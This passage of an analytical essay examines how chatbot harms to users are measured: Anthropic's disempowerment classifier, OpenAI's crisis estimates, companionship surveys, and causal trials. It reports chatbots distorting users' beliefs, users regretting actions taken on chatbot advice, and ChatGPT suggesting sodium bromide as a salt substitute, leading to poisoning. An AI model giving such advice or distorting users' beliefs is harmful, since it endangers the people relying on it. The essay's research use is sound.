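To check the classifier, Opus 4.5, a human labeller rated 50 English conversations on all seven scales, for 350 ratings in total. The classifier gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. That is respectable for a subjective task, but an error of one level can matter a lot when the higher level is rare. The clusters for reality distortion cover 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential. If these come from the main sample, about 6,000 were moderate and 1,140 were severe. If the classifier had rated a tenth of the truly moderate cases as severe, these could account for around half of the severe ones. It could equally have rated severe cases as moderate, and 50 conversations are far too few to tell which error was more common. The check also didn't measure accuracy in other languages.

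The validation for signs of actual disempowerment was even more limited. Sharma and colleagues adjusted the classifier's instructions until the results matched their own judgement on a handful of real examples. They argue that if the classifier were prone to false alarms, their search for those examples would have turned up many spurious cases. That makes a high error rate unlikely, but even a low one could account for many of the reported cases. About 13,000 conversations had moderate or severe action distortion potential, and wrongly flagging 1% of them would produce about 130 false cases, nearly half of the 270 found.

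The screening step mainly causes missed cases. In a test on 5,000 conversations, it removed about 12% of those that the full classifiers would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. This loss is small compared with the other uncertainties, and it was smaller among the more severe cases.

Some clusters were rated incorrectly. One cluster rated as moderate vulnerability consists of extended role play about fictional characters in crisis, with only two users briefly mentioning distress of their own. In some conversations flagged for treating the AI as an authority, users instead demanded that Claude call them "Master". Sharma and colleagues say that their results are not high-precision estimates.

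The study also examined each conversation separately. If someone asks Claude about a neighbour they find suspicious in 30 short chats over two months, each chat may look mild even if together they show a delusion taking hold. Actual harm is especially easy to miss, because the user has to mention it in the same conversation. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their figures for actual disempowerment are probably a lower bound. They are probably right, though false alarms would inflate the figures.

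### The rising trend comes from a different sample

Sharma and colleagues also report that disempowerment potential increased between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. The December sample covers only one week, so they measured the trend using 563,612 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which Anthropic keeps for longer than ordinary conversations.

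People choose whether to rate a conversation, and they may do so mostly when it has gone very well or very badly. In August 2025, about 1% of rated conversations showed signs that reality distortion had happened, about twenty times the rate in the general sample that December. Sharma and colleagues warn against comparing the two rates directly, and with a gap this large, it is also hard to assume that trends in the two samples would match.

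More conversations about personal matters can't fully explain the increase, because the rates also rose within the highest-risk subjects. Vulnerability grew more than the other amplifying factors. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have begun to rate their conversations. Improvements to Claude could also have contributed. If 20 of 1,000 rated conversations have disempowerment potential and 480 are complaints about simple mistakes, a better model that halves the complaints would raise the share with disempowerment potential from 2% to 2.6%, even though there are still only 20 of them.

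The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, and Sharma and colleagues don't attribute it to any one cause. They treat it as a reason to keep monitoring, which is all the evidence supports.

Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to the average rated conversation. Conversations in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief also got a thumbs up more often than average, but those in which users had acted on advice and regretted it did not. A provider therefore can't rely on satisfaction ratings to find people whose beliefs a chatbot has distorted, because they may be more satisfied than most users.

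### OpenAI's estimates of people in crisis

OpenAI has published rates for people as well as for messages, which makes its figures more useful for judging how many users may be in trouble. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), from 27 October, gives estimates for three kinds of distress. The third column below applies them to the 800 million weekly users that ChatGPT had that month:

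| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Number of users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Of the two suicide figures, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Someone who writes that their family would be better off without them might count towards the second figure but not the first, so the number of users with any sign of suicidal thoughts is probably above 1.2 million.

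Some people belong in more than one row. The number of people showing at least one sign in a given week would be 1.2 million if the groups overlapped as much as possible, and about 3 million if they didn't overlap at all. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reported hundreds of thousands of users at risk each week, which matches only the psychosis figure. "At risk" is also stronger than OpenAI's wording, which refers to possible signs.

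Many people with mental illness aren't in the table. OpenAI focused on psychosis and mania partly because its work on suicide already covered the most acute form of depression. Someone who is severely depressed but gives no sign of suicidal thoughts, psychosis or unusual attachment wouldn't appear in any row.

OpenAI says that small differences in measurement can significantly change numbers this low, and that its estimates may change substantially. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI accepts some false alarms, without saying how many, to catch a useful share of real cases.

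The published rate does set a limit. If OpenAI simply reported the share of users its system flagged, the false-alarm rate for psychosis and mania can't be much above 0.07%, because at that level every flag would be wrong. Below the limit, a wide range of true rates would produce the same published figure:

| Invented error rates | True rate behind a measured 0.07% | Weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of cases caught, 0.05% false alarms | 0.025% | 200,000 |
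| 80% caught, 0.01% false alarms | 0.075% | 600,000 |
| 50% caught, 0.01% false alarms | 0.12% | 960,000 |

The estimates may miss some cases. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that when ChatGPT fails to block content it should have blocked, the cause is usually a classifier underestimating the content's severity. That classifier serves a different purpose from the one behind the estimates, but its errors show that OpenAI's systems can underestimate severity as well as overestimate it.

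At these rates, a general usage sample can reveal little about such users. At 0.01%, only about ten of the 100,000 messages in OpenAI's monthly Signals sample would show possible psychosis or mania, too few to break down by age or country even if Signals had a category for them.

In the October post, OpenAI also estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65% in conversations about severe mental-health symptoms and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. But it doesn't say how common such responses were before the update, so nobody outside the company can work out how many people still receive them.

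OpenAI's test results don't reliably show how many people receive responses that fall short of its standards. The updated model met those standards in 91% of test conversations about suicide and self-harm, but OpenAI chose the tests because earlier models had struggled with them, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* states that the error rates don't represent average use. Applying the 9% failure rate to 1.2 million people would give 108,000, but the real number could be much lower.

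### What "fewer than one in a thousand" supports

Sharma and colleagues summarize their results by saying that severe forms of disempowerment potential occur in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, which is true of each form separately. The plain-language summary of *Who's in Charge?* on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, puts severe risks at under 0.1% of conversations overall, but the published rates don't establish this. Severe reality distortion potential alone occurs in 0.076% of conversations, and the other two severe forms are each somewhat less common. Depending on how much the three overlap, the share of conversations with at least one could be anywhere from 0.076% to nearly 0.23%.

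Even the narrower claim is about conversations, so the share of users affected could be higher than one in a thousand. If conversations with severe reality distortion potential were spread randomly across users, rather than concentrated among the same people, someone who has five conversations a week would have an 18% chance of at least one such conversation in a year.

The claim does support the conclusion that a classifier is very unlikely to rate an ordinary conversation with Claude as severely disempowering. This is useful evidence against the idea that chatbots mostly disempower people severely, but weak evidence that the total harm is small. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the same rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 daily conversations with severe reality distortion potential and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user. They chose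 100 million as a conservative illustration. The calculation uses Claude's rates, though, and they expect other chatbots' rates to differ because their models and users differ.

None of these totals measures how many people came to harm. Measuring that would take evidence from outside the chat, such as clinical records. The totals can also make a chatbot look responsible for distress that its users already had. Among 800 million people, many will be suicidal in any given week whether or not they use ChatGPT, and OpenAI itself notes that emotional distress exists in every society.

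Providers have a good argument for publishing such rates anyway. Tamkin and colleagues point out that the public knows very little about how people use AI, while the companies that have the data face competitive pressure to keep it private. OpenAI also measures harms as a step towards reducing them. It defines a type of harm, estimates how common it is, changes the model and measures again. Even a biased classifier can help show whether the harm has become less common, as long as the classifier stays the same and its errors don't change with the model. But OpenAI warns that its methods will evolve, so later figures may not be comparable with those from October 2025.

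A low percentage can also serve a company's interests, because "0.07%" sounds more reassuring than "560,000 people". The best safeguard is for providers to publish enough information for others to check the number. Sharma and colleagues do this better than OpenAI, reporting how often their classifier agreed with a human and releasing its full instructions so that other companies can run the same test on their own chatbots. OpenAI's October post gives no error rates for the classifiers behind its estimates. If OpenAI published the share of real cases they catch and the share of other users they wrongly flag, outsiders could at least narrow the current range of 200,000 to 960,000.

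## Companion apps, rival chatbots and people who use none

If OpenAI published those error rates, outsiders would know more about ChatGPT's users, but many claims about social effects concern chatbots in general. Some people confide in companion apps such as Character.AI or Replika, and about half of American adults use no chatbot. Researchers can't tell from one provider's logs how these people differ from that provider's users. This is partly why two publications from 2025 gave such different answers about companionship.

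### A percentage and a ranking

Chatterji and colleagues classified 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as relationships and personal reflection and 0.4% as games and role play. Six months earlier, the researcher Marc Zao-Sanders had ranked therapy and companionship first among 100 uses of generative AI, up from second the year before.

The New Savanna blog post *Therapy/Companionship is currently the top use of generative AI* (2025) reproduces the method note for the ranking in its title. Experts picked out uses from public discussion, mostly on Reddit, and scored each from 0 to 10 for reach and for usefulness. Therapy and companionship, treated as one use, scored 9 for reach and 7 for usefulness. The note gives no rule for converting posts into scores, and Belshaw, in *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?*, complains that it contains no methodology at all.

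In a footnote, Chatterji and colleagues say they believe Zao-Sanders got an unrepresentative mix of uses because he collected and labelled posts and articles by hand. They are very likely right, because few people post on Reddit about routine uses such as shortening an email. If one in 50 people who confide in a chatbot posts about it, but only one in 5,000 who use one for email does, the two uses would produce the same number of posts even if email were a hundred times as common.

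People who post about a use of chatbots haven't always tried it themselves. New Savanna reproduces four of the quotations that Zao-Sanders filed under therapy and companionship. One is from a person with a brain injury who talks to the chatbot every day. The other three are an idea for an app, a prediction about lonely people, and a remark by someone who had read a thread about other people's use.

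According to Puck's *New Harvard study what people are really using AI for*, the much larger 2026 edition draws more than 12,000 uses from a year of social media posts, and its top ten includes relationship guidance, tarot readings and fan fiction. But it still covers only people who post, just as a larger usage log still covers only that provider's users.

### How the two results can both be right

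OpenAI's criticism weakens the ranking, but it doesn't make 1.9% the right figure for chatbots in general. The two results also measure different things.

The top-ranked use of chatbots could have almost any share of total use. If 100 uses cover everything people do with chatbots, the top one might account for barely more than 1%, so ranking first is consistent with OpenAI's figure. The ranking also depends on how narrowly someone defines each use. Zao-Sanders combined therapy and companionship into one entry, whereas OpenAI's classifier can split such conversations among at least four topics.

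The two figures also measure different things, since Zao-Sanders's reach score is meant to capture how widely people have adopted a use and OpenAI's percentage measures that use's share of messages.

Chatterji and colleagues expect ChatGPT's users to resemble the average chatbot user more closely than other companies' users do, because ChatGPT has so many more of them. They cite an estimate that it had over ten times as many visitors as Claude or Copilot in April 2025. Their expectation seems reasonable for recipes or emails, but it is less convincing for companionship, because people who want a companion can choose a product made for it.

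Some invented numbers give a sense of how much this could matter. Say companion apps carry 5% of all chatbot messages, 80% of those messages are companionship, and every other chatbot is like ChatGPT, at 2.3% if we count role play. The share across all chatbots would be

0.95 × 2.3% + 0.05 × 80% = 6.2%

That is almost three times the ChatGPT figure, but it still wouldn't put companionship near the top of OpenAI's list of broad topics. Three of those topics cover nearly 80% of ChatGPT use, so the largest must account for at least about 26%. For companionship to overtake it, companion apps would need to carry around 23% of all chatbot messages.

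Differences between platforms could mean that 1.9% seriously underestimates companionship's share of all chatbot use, but they are probably not large enough to make it the main use. Zao-Sanders's ranking is decent evidence that people often talk about using chatbots for companionship, but it is poor evidence of how common that use is.

### Support and companionship on Claude

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) searched about 4.5 million conversations on the Free and Pro plans for "affective" ones, in which someone talks to Claude out of an emotional or psychological need. These covered interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship, and romantic or sexual role play.

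The researchers first removed requests for content such as stories and fictional dialogue, reasoning that the user was treating Claude as a tool. They also dropped role play with fewer than four human messages. That left 131,484 affective conversations, or 2.9% of the original sample, most of them interpersonal advice and coaching.

Anthropic says this agrees with OpenAI's research. The figures are close, but they use quite different definitions. Anthropic's coaching category includes job-search strategy, which OpenAI would probably put under another topic. Its counselling category includes therapists who use Claude to write clinical documents and have no emotional need of their own. But Anthropic's count may leave out someone who spends every evening writing a love story with a character, along with novelists.

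The University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice* describes a later Anthropic study of a million conversations, which found that about 6% involved requests for personal advice. Only 12% of those requests, or about 0.7% of all the conversations, were about relationships. More than half were about careers or health.

| What the study counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Romantic or sexual role play on Claude | under 0.1% of conversations |
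| Companionship and role play on Claude | under 0.5% of conversations |
| Relationships and personal reflection on ChatGPT | 1.9% of messages |
| All affective conversations on Claude | 2.9% of conversations |
| Requests for personal advice on Claude | about 6% of conversations |

Researchers can therefore find a share below 0.5% or one of 6% for the same chatbot, depending on what they look for. Anyone who quotes such a figure needs to include the definition.

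The role-play figure is low partly because Anthropic trains Claude to discourage romantic and sexual role play. Users whom Claude turns down may go to another app, which lowers Claude's share without reducing the total amount of role play. Anthropic warns that platforms built for role play or companionship may show very different patterns. It also did not analyze individual users and deliberately left out extreme use, so the study can't show how many people depend on Claude for company.

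### What adults and teenagers report

Surveys can reach people whatever chatbot they use. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults by Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. When asked, "Do you ever use an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot?", 49% said yes. Those people then answered yes or no to each purpose on a list, including "For emotional support or advice" and "For companionship".

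*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports Pew's latest survey of teenagers, from autumn 2025. Of the 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 surveyed, 64% used chatbots, as Courthouse News reported.

| Group | Purpose | Everyone in the group | Chatbot users only |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, February 2026 | Emotional support or advice | 10% | 20% |
| US adults, February 2026 | Companionship | 4% | 8% |
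| US teenagers, autumn 2025 | Emotional support or advice | 12% | about 19% |
| US teenagers, autumn 2025 | Casual conversation | 16% | 25% |

(The last two figures for teenage users are the overall shares divided by 64%.)

Younger adults are much more likely than older adults to turn to chatbots for emotional support or companionship. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that 20% of adults under 30 say they get emotional support from chatbots, compared with 2% of those 65 and older. For companionship, the figures are 7% and 1%.

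A fifth of adult chatbot users in America say they use one for emotional support, while 1.9% of ChatGPT messages are about relationships and personal reflection. These figures needn't conflict. If a fifth of users wrote as much as everyone else and sent a tenth of their messages for emotional support, those messages would be 2% of the total. If they wrote twice as much as everyone else, they would send a third of all messages, and about 6% of theirs would be enough. These calculations show only that the figures are compatible, because the survey and the message log differ in population, dates and definitions.

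Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that studies children and media, published far higher figures for teenagers in 2025. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites its finding that 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one regularly. Yet Pew, surveying later that year, found that only 64% used chatbots of any kind. Some teenagers will have tried a companion and given it up, but that can't explain how 52% use companions regularly when 12% have gone to a chatbot for emotional support. Most likely the surveys defined "companion" differently, so a teenager who jokes with a chatbot for fun counts as a companion user in one but not the other. The 72% shouldn't be read as the share of teenagers who have an artificial friend.

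### Where surveys go wrong

People may misreport their AI use in surveys. Chatterji and colleagues mention research suggesting that such self-reports are biased, and people may well want to hide emotional use. Most of the adults Pew surveyed answered online, which probably reduced misreporting because they didn't have to tell an interviewer.

Other respondents may not know the answer. One in ten adults in Pew's survey weren't sure whether they had ever read an AI summary at the top of a search page. People also classify their own behaviour in unexpected ways. In the Character.AI survey by Zhang and colleagues, far more people described a chatbot as something like a friend than named companionship as their main reason for using it. Pew's phrase "emotional support or advice" is also ambiguous, and some people who asked for advice about a landlord may have ticked it.

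The word "ever" groups someone who asked for comfort once with someone who asks every night. Pew also now asks "do you ever use" instead of "have you ever used", so a person who talked to a chatbot daily for a year and then quit would count as a non-user. This is the same survivorship problem that affects logs.

Non-response is harder to judge. Of the people Pew invited to this survey, 87% took part, which sounds excellent. But they were already members of a standing panel, and most people whom Pew had approached over the years never joined it or later left. Multiplying the stages together gives

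12% × 74% × 40% × 87% ≈ 3%

for the recruitment survey, the invitation to join, staying active, and this survey. A low response rate causes bias only if the people who answer differ from those who don't, just as coverage does in a log. Pew weights its results to match the population on age, education, how often people use the internet and even how much they volunteer, but not on loneliness or mental health.

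If 5% of adults were severely isolated, and 40% of them and 3% of everyone else used a chatbot for companionship, the true rate would be 4.85%. If isolated people were half as likely as others to take part in a survey and the weights didn't correct for it, they would make up only 2.6% of the sample. The survey estimate would then be 3.9%, almost the same as Pew's actual 4%.

Some people have no chance of taking part in these surveys. Pew's adult survey covers only people living outside institutions, so it misses patients in long-stay psychiatric care. McClain and colleagues recruited teenagers through their parents and describe their results as representing teenagers who live with their parents. That excludes teenagers in care or without a home, who may need someone to talk to more than most teenagers do.

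Surveys that recruit on websites for paid online work include few people who have never used a chatbot. In *Attention to Non-Adopters*, Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues (2025) report that only 5% of US online crowdworkers had never used a chat model, while 66% of Americans had never used ChatGPT. Matching such a sample to the population on age and gender won't correct for the missing non-users.

Even so, Pew's figure of 10% is better evidence about American adults than any share from a provider's log, because Pew at least started with a random sample of addresses and counted people. The survey is weakest for small groups. Only half the sample answered the question about Character.AI, and 3% of them said they used it. That is about 77 people, too few to say much about who uses the app.

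### People who use companion apps

Other ways of counting Character.AI's users give widely different results. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, used two panels of Americans whose web browsing was recorded. In 2024 data from the company Comscore, 15.1% of chatbot users visited Character.AI, but its share was below 0.1% in the team's own 2025 data.

The platform probably didn't collapse. The 2025 panel had 308 adults who used Chrome on Windows and had mostly joined through Facebook advertisements, and it couldn't record phone use. The two columns also probably measure different things. The 2024 shares add up to about 123%, as expected if people use several chatbots. The 2025 shares add up to almost exactly 100%, and DeepSeek, another chatbot, has 0.1%, although one person out of 308 would be 0.3%. The 2025 column therefore looks like a share of activity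 rather than a share of people. Pew's 3% of adults is about 6% of chatbot users, which falls between the 2024 and 2025 figures.

User counts don't measure what people talk about. Donated chats give some idea, but only for people willing to share them, such as Zhang and colleagues' donors. Chu and colleagues began with 553 donated transcripts, 496 from Character.AI and 57 from Replika. After they removed conversations too short to be useful and role play unconnected to the user's real identity, 98 Character.AI and 47 Replika transcripts remained.

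The filter makes sense for a study of how chatbots respond to real distress. But it removed four-fifths of the Character.AI transcripts from a study of companion apps, perhaps including some from people who express their distress through a character. The remaining Character.AI transcripts involved either personal disclosure or, less predictably, help with coding. The Replika transcripts were either brief introductions or long sessions of venting and role play. Half had about 30 turns or fewer, but the average was 564, so a few very long conversations account for most of the turns.

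Chu and colleagues compared these transcripts with conversations that 110 participants had with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, once a week for four weeks. They labelled each message for signs of vulnerability and each reply by type, then estimated how likely each chatbot was to give each type of reply. When people expressed distress about themselves, GPT-4.1 was about 30 percentage points more likely than Replika, and 25 points more likely than Character.AI, to offer practical help such as advice. Replika tended to ask questions and express warmth.

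Chu and colleagues caution that these are differences between datasets, since the GPT-4.1 conversations came from a controlled study and the others from donors. If the contrast is even roughly right, it limits how well a provider's figures apply to other chatbots. In the coverage formula, the rate outside the log can differ from the rate inside it because different people use other chatbots, or because those chatbots treat the same people differently. Even if OpenAI knew the mental health of Replika's users, it might still be unable to predict from ChatGPT's log how those users fare.

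### Several chatbots, or one that nobody else can see

Many people don't belong to one provider. In Pew's survey, 44% of adults used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot, 14% Meta AI, 8% Grok, 6% Claude and 3% Character.AI. That adds up to 116%, though only 49% used any chatbot, so the average user has about 2.4 of them. (The true average may be a little lower, because some people who use Meta AI inside another app might not think of it as a chatbot.)

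Adding up the providers' user totals would therefore count most people more than once. Adding up their counts of people in crisis could also count some people twice. If two chatbots share the same 100 users and each provider finds two people in crisis, together they could have found two, three or four different people.

A provider also sees only part of a person's chatbot use. Someone who writes code with Claude and talks to a Character.AI companion until three in the morning appears in Anthropic's data as a programmer with regular habits. A person who spends an hour a day on each of four chatbots might not count as a heavy user of any of them. Studies of one provider's logs will tend to miss heavy use that is spread across several chatbots.

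When people run a model on their own computer, no provider has a log of their conversations. Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and anyone with a good enough computer can download them and chat offline. Download counts are a poor guide to how many people do this, because one enthusiast may download ten models and one company may download a single model for thousands of staff. These users are probably few and technically minded. But privacy and freedom from a provider's content rules are good reasons to run a model locally, so these users' chats would include conversations that people don't want on a company's servers. A survey could ask about local models, though Pew's list of chatbots doesn't include them.

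### WildChat and ShareChat as substitutes

Researchers without access to a provider's log often use public collections of conversations. One is WildChat, whose users got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their chats. It now holds about 3.2 million conversations.

ChatGPT and its rivals let users create public links to their conversations. For *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) searched for these links in the Internet Archive, which saves copies of web pages, and collected 142,808 conversations from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. The users chose to make these conversations public, which is not quite the same as agreeing to take part in research.

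Yan and colleagues argue that their data are more authentic than WildChat's, because people who know that researchers are watching may behave differently. That is a fair point about what people type, but the conversations are selected afterwards, when someone decides to share them. People will share clever answers, funny failures and useful code more often than a conversation about a marriage. The link also has to end up somewhere the archive saves, so a chat sent privately to a friend is unlikely to be included.

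OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of user messages in ShareChat as toxic, while WildChat reported 6.05% for its own. Both datasets contain conversations with OpenAI's models, so much of the gap probably comes from how the conversations were collected. People tidy up what they publish, as in ShareChat, while WildChat's free service, which required no account, may have attracted people who wanted to test the chatbot's limits. Neither figure is a good estimate for ordinary ChatGPT users.

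ShareChat is more useful for comparing platforms. Yan and colleagues used a language model to sort user messages into 24 topics, and it agreed with human labels 82% of the time. Information seeking made up 63.3% of requests on Perplexity, which is built around web search, but 34.2% on ChatGPT. Technical help made up a larger share of requests on Claude, at 17.0%, than on any other platform. These differences fit what the products are for, so they are probably real, though people may also share different kinds of conversations from different products. Averages across platforms are much less informative because ChatGPT supplied 72% of the conversations and Claude only 946, and those proportions depend on which links the archive happened to hold.

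Both collections have the same gaps for research on vulnerable people. Neither includes a companion app. ShareChat has user identifiers only for Perplexity, so nobody can count the people behind the conversations from the other platforms. Researchers can use such data to find out what kinds of conversation occur or to test a classifier in public, but not to find out how common anything is.

### People who use no chatbot

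In Pew's survey, 51% of adults said they didn't use chatbots. On average, they were older and poorer than users. Among people aged 65 and over, 23% used chatbots, compared with 66% of those under 30. Among people with lower incomes, 41% used them, compared with 66% of those with upper incomes.

Zhou and colleagues argue that many people who rarely or never use chatbots would like to but find it hard to learn how. They interviewed 23 people who never used chatbots or did so only once every couple of months, and several said they wanted to learn but had nobody to teach them. Pew's larger survey gives this less support. Among its non-users, 60% named lack of interest as a major reason, 54% named worry about their personal information, and 29% named not knowing how. Only a fifth thought they were at least somewhat likely to use a chatbot within a year. Some may have lost interest because nobody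 had shown them how to use one. Still, Pew's figures suggest that most non-users aren't people who want to learn but don't know how.

Zhou and colleagues also surveyed 136 infrequent or non-users and 94 regular users through Prolific. The first group was more than four times as likely to put physical tasks among their three most important tasks, and 60% more likely to choose caring for others. People who take online surveys but avoid chatbots are unusual, so the exact ratios may not hold elsewhere. But carers may be missing from a chatbot's logs, so a shortage of messages about caring for a relative doesn't show that they have no use for help.

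Some people who don't use chatbots still encounter the technology elsewhere. Six in ten adults in Pew's survey read the AI summaries that appear above search results, while 49% use a chatbot. At least 11% of adults therefore read these summaries but say they don't use a chatbot.

Other effects reach non-users through people who do use chatbots. Sharma and colleagues found people sending their partners apologies that Claude wrote, and those partners may never have opened a chatbot. Gholami and colleagues cite studies in which activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, fell after ChatGPT's release, so a programmer who refuses to use AI finds fewer new answers there. However, in the Comscore data, people visited more websites after they started using chatbots.

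Such spillovers also distort comparisons between users and non-users, the most natural way to measure what chatbots do. Suppose chatbot use leads each user to spend two fewer evenings a month with friends, and the non-users among those friends lose one evening each because the users are less often free. A perfectly accurate survey of both groups would find a difference of one evening, which is only half of the effect on users. The comparison would also miss the non-users' loss, because it treats them as an unaffected baseline.

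## What happens after the conversation ends

Most claims about the social effects of chatbots are about what happens off the platform, such as whether people spend fewer evenings with friends. Chatbot logs don't record these outcomes. Even if researchers could add every excluded account, rival chatbot and companion app to the logs, they would have a complete record of what people typed but still wouldn't know what happened to them afterward.

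PBS's *Using an AI chatbot for therapy or health advice?* (2025) reports that a 60-year-old man poisoned himself and became psychotic after ChatGPT suggested that he replace the salt in his diet with sodium bromide, a toxin used in treating wastewater. A complete log of his chats would contain a conversation about diet, which a classifier would probably label as health or cooking. A classifier for psychosis would find nothing unless he kept chatting after he became ill. Someone could discover the harm only by knowing both what ChatGPT had told him and what was wrong with him.

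Users sometimes come back and write about what happened, but whether they do can depend on how things went. Suppose 100 people confront their boss using a chatbot's script. Ten get a raise and ten lose their job. If eight of those who lost their job return for help with a CV, and two of those who got a raise return to say thank you, the log contains four job losses for every raise, although the two were equally common.

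### When someone stops writing

Suppose 1,000 ChatGPT users write about suicidal thoughts in the same week, and a month later 320 of them have stopped using it. Some have recovered, some got bored, and some now talk to a rival app. A few may be in hospital without their phones, and one or two may have died. For all 320, the log contains only the date of their last activity.

Suppose 320 of 1,000 users who mentioned suicide to ChatGPT later stopped using it. OpenAI could compare them with 1,000 similar users who never mentioned suicide. If 300 of those also stopped, the first group lost 20 more people than expected. But 20 is a net figure, and different events could produce it. Twenty people could have stopped because they were admitted to hospital. Or 60 extra people may have left because they felt worse, while 40 who would normally have left stayed because they had nobody else to talk to.

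Deaths are especially hard to distinguish from ordinary departures. If 30% of users fall silent in a month and one in 10,000 dies, about one silent account in 3,000 belongs to someone who has died. If a chatbot doubled the death rate, the share of silent accounts would rise only from 30% to 30.01%.

When people drop out of the data for reasons connected with the outcome, medical researchers call it informative censoring. In a trial, researchers can phone the people who dropped out or check a death register. A chatbot provider may have only an email address, and someone who signed up for help with cover letters hasn't agreed to follow-up calls about their health.

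### From "heavy users are lonelier" to "heavy use causes loneliness"

Even a study that follows everyone and records how each person fared can get the cause wrong, because people who are already lonely or ill may choose to use chatbots more. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 articles, reports that problematic use, marked by dependency and withdrawal, correlates with symptoms of mental illness. Claims about harm often start from correlations like this one.

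Suppose a study finds that heavy users are lonelier than light users. To conclude that heavy use makes people in general lonelier, we need at least five further premises:

1. The heavy users were no lonelier than the light users before they began.
2. Nothing else happened that made people both lonelier and more inclined to chat.
3. The people who left the study don't account for the difference.
4. The hours matter in themselves, rather than what people talked about or which chatbot they used.
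5. The people in the study resemble heavy and light users elsewhere.

If the first premise is false, a chatbot that has no effect on anyone can look harmful. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people are lonely, and half of the lonely people (100) and a tenth of the others (80) become heavy users. Then 56% of heavy users are lonely (100 of 180), compared with 12% of everyone else (100 of 820).

Researchers can deal with this by measuring loneliness at the start and comparing people who began at the same level, but the second premise can still fail. Suppose 1,000 people start out equally lonely, and during the study 100 of them go through a break-up, which raises their loneliness by one point. Sixty of those 100 become heavy users of the chatbot, as do 90 of the other 900. On average, heavy users end up 0.40 points lonelier than they started (60 of 150 had a break-up), and light users 0.05 points lonelier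 (40 of 850). The chatbot again had no effect on loneliness, but researchers couldn't tell that from the starting measurement.

Random assignment solves both problems, provided that researchers randomize the thing they want to draw a conclusion about.

### A trial that randomized the chatbot but not the hours

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, the companion to the log study of ChatGPT's heaviest voice users. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, non-personal or freely chosen). Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional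 dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

The participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier and less social, even after adjustment for their starting levels. They also scored higher for dependence and problematic use. This is the trial's best-known finding, but it isn't an experimental result, because participants chose how far to go beyond five minutes. A heading in the results says that usage "impacts" loneliness, but the design supports only the abstract's wording, that higher usage "correlated" with it.

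The adjustment for starting loneliness matters a lot. Other things equal, someone who began one point lonelier than another participant finished about 0.88 points lonelier, so most of the differences between people at the end already existed at the start. A break-up or an illness during the month could still have increased both chatbot use and loneliness. To test the claim about hours directly, researchers would have to randomize the hours, for instance by paying a randomly chosen half of the participants to cut down.

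The trial also had no comparison group that went without a chatbot. Average loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, and Fang and colleagues say that holidays or the season could explain both declines. We therefore can't tell from the trial whether ChatGPT makes people more or less lonely than they would be without a chatbot.

The researchers did randomize the type of chatbot and the topic, so the results for those should be firmer. At a given amount of daily use, people assigned to either voice finished slightly less lonely than those assigned to text (by 0.04 and 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4), and people assigned to personal topics finished slightly lonelier than those with a free choice (by 0.03). But holding daily use constant weakens these comparisons, because the assignment itself changed how much people chatted. Those with the engaging voice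 averaged 6.16 minutes a day and those with text 4.35. Comparing people from both groups who chatted for six minutes therefore means comparing unusually keen text users with ordinary voice users. If keen users tend to be lonelier, text will look worse even if the type of chatbot makes no difference.

The trial's sample is also selective. Average use was 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, so the trial doesn't rule out serious harm to people who talk to a chatbot all evening. Most participants (71.5%) had never used a companion chatbot, and those who had used one tended to score higher for dependence at the end. Fang and colleagues add that four weeks may be too short to reveal long-term effects.

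### Chat logs linked to hospital records

Researchers can also measure the outcome outside the chat and connect it to the conversation. Chen, Li and colleagues did this in *Directional AI Advice* (2026), at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June and early July 2025. When patients booked online with one of 117 participating doctors, the researchers randomly gave half of them a link to a medical chatbot. They matched the chatbot's logs to the hospital's records of 11,666 completed visits.

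Patients used the chatbot before only 998 (17.1%) of the 5,828 visits for which they were offered it. Users were more often young, male, employed and new to the hospital than non-users. Chen and colleagues compared everyone who was offered the chatbot, whether or not they used it, with everyone who wasn't. This comparison is fair because the offer was random, whereas comparing users with non-users would have meant comparing younger patients with older ones. However, including the 83% of visits for which patients were offered the chatbot but didn't use it dilutes the effect.

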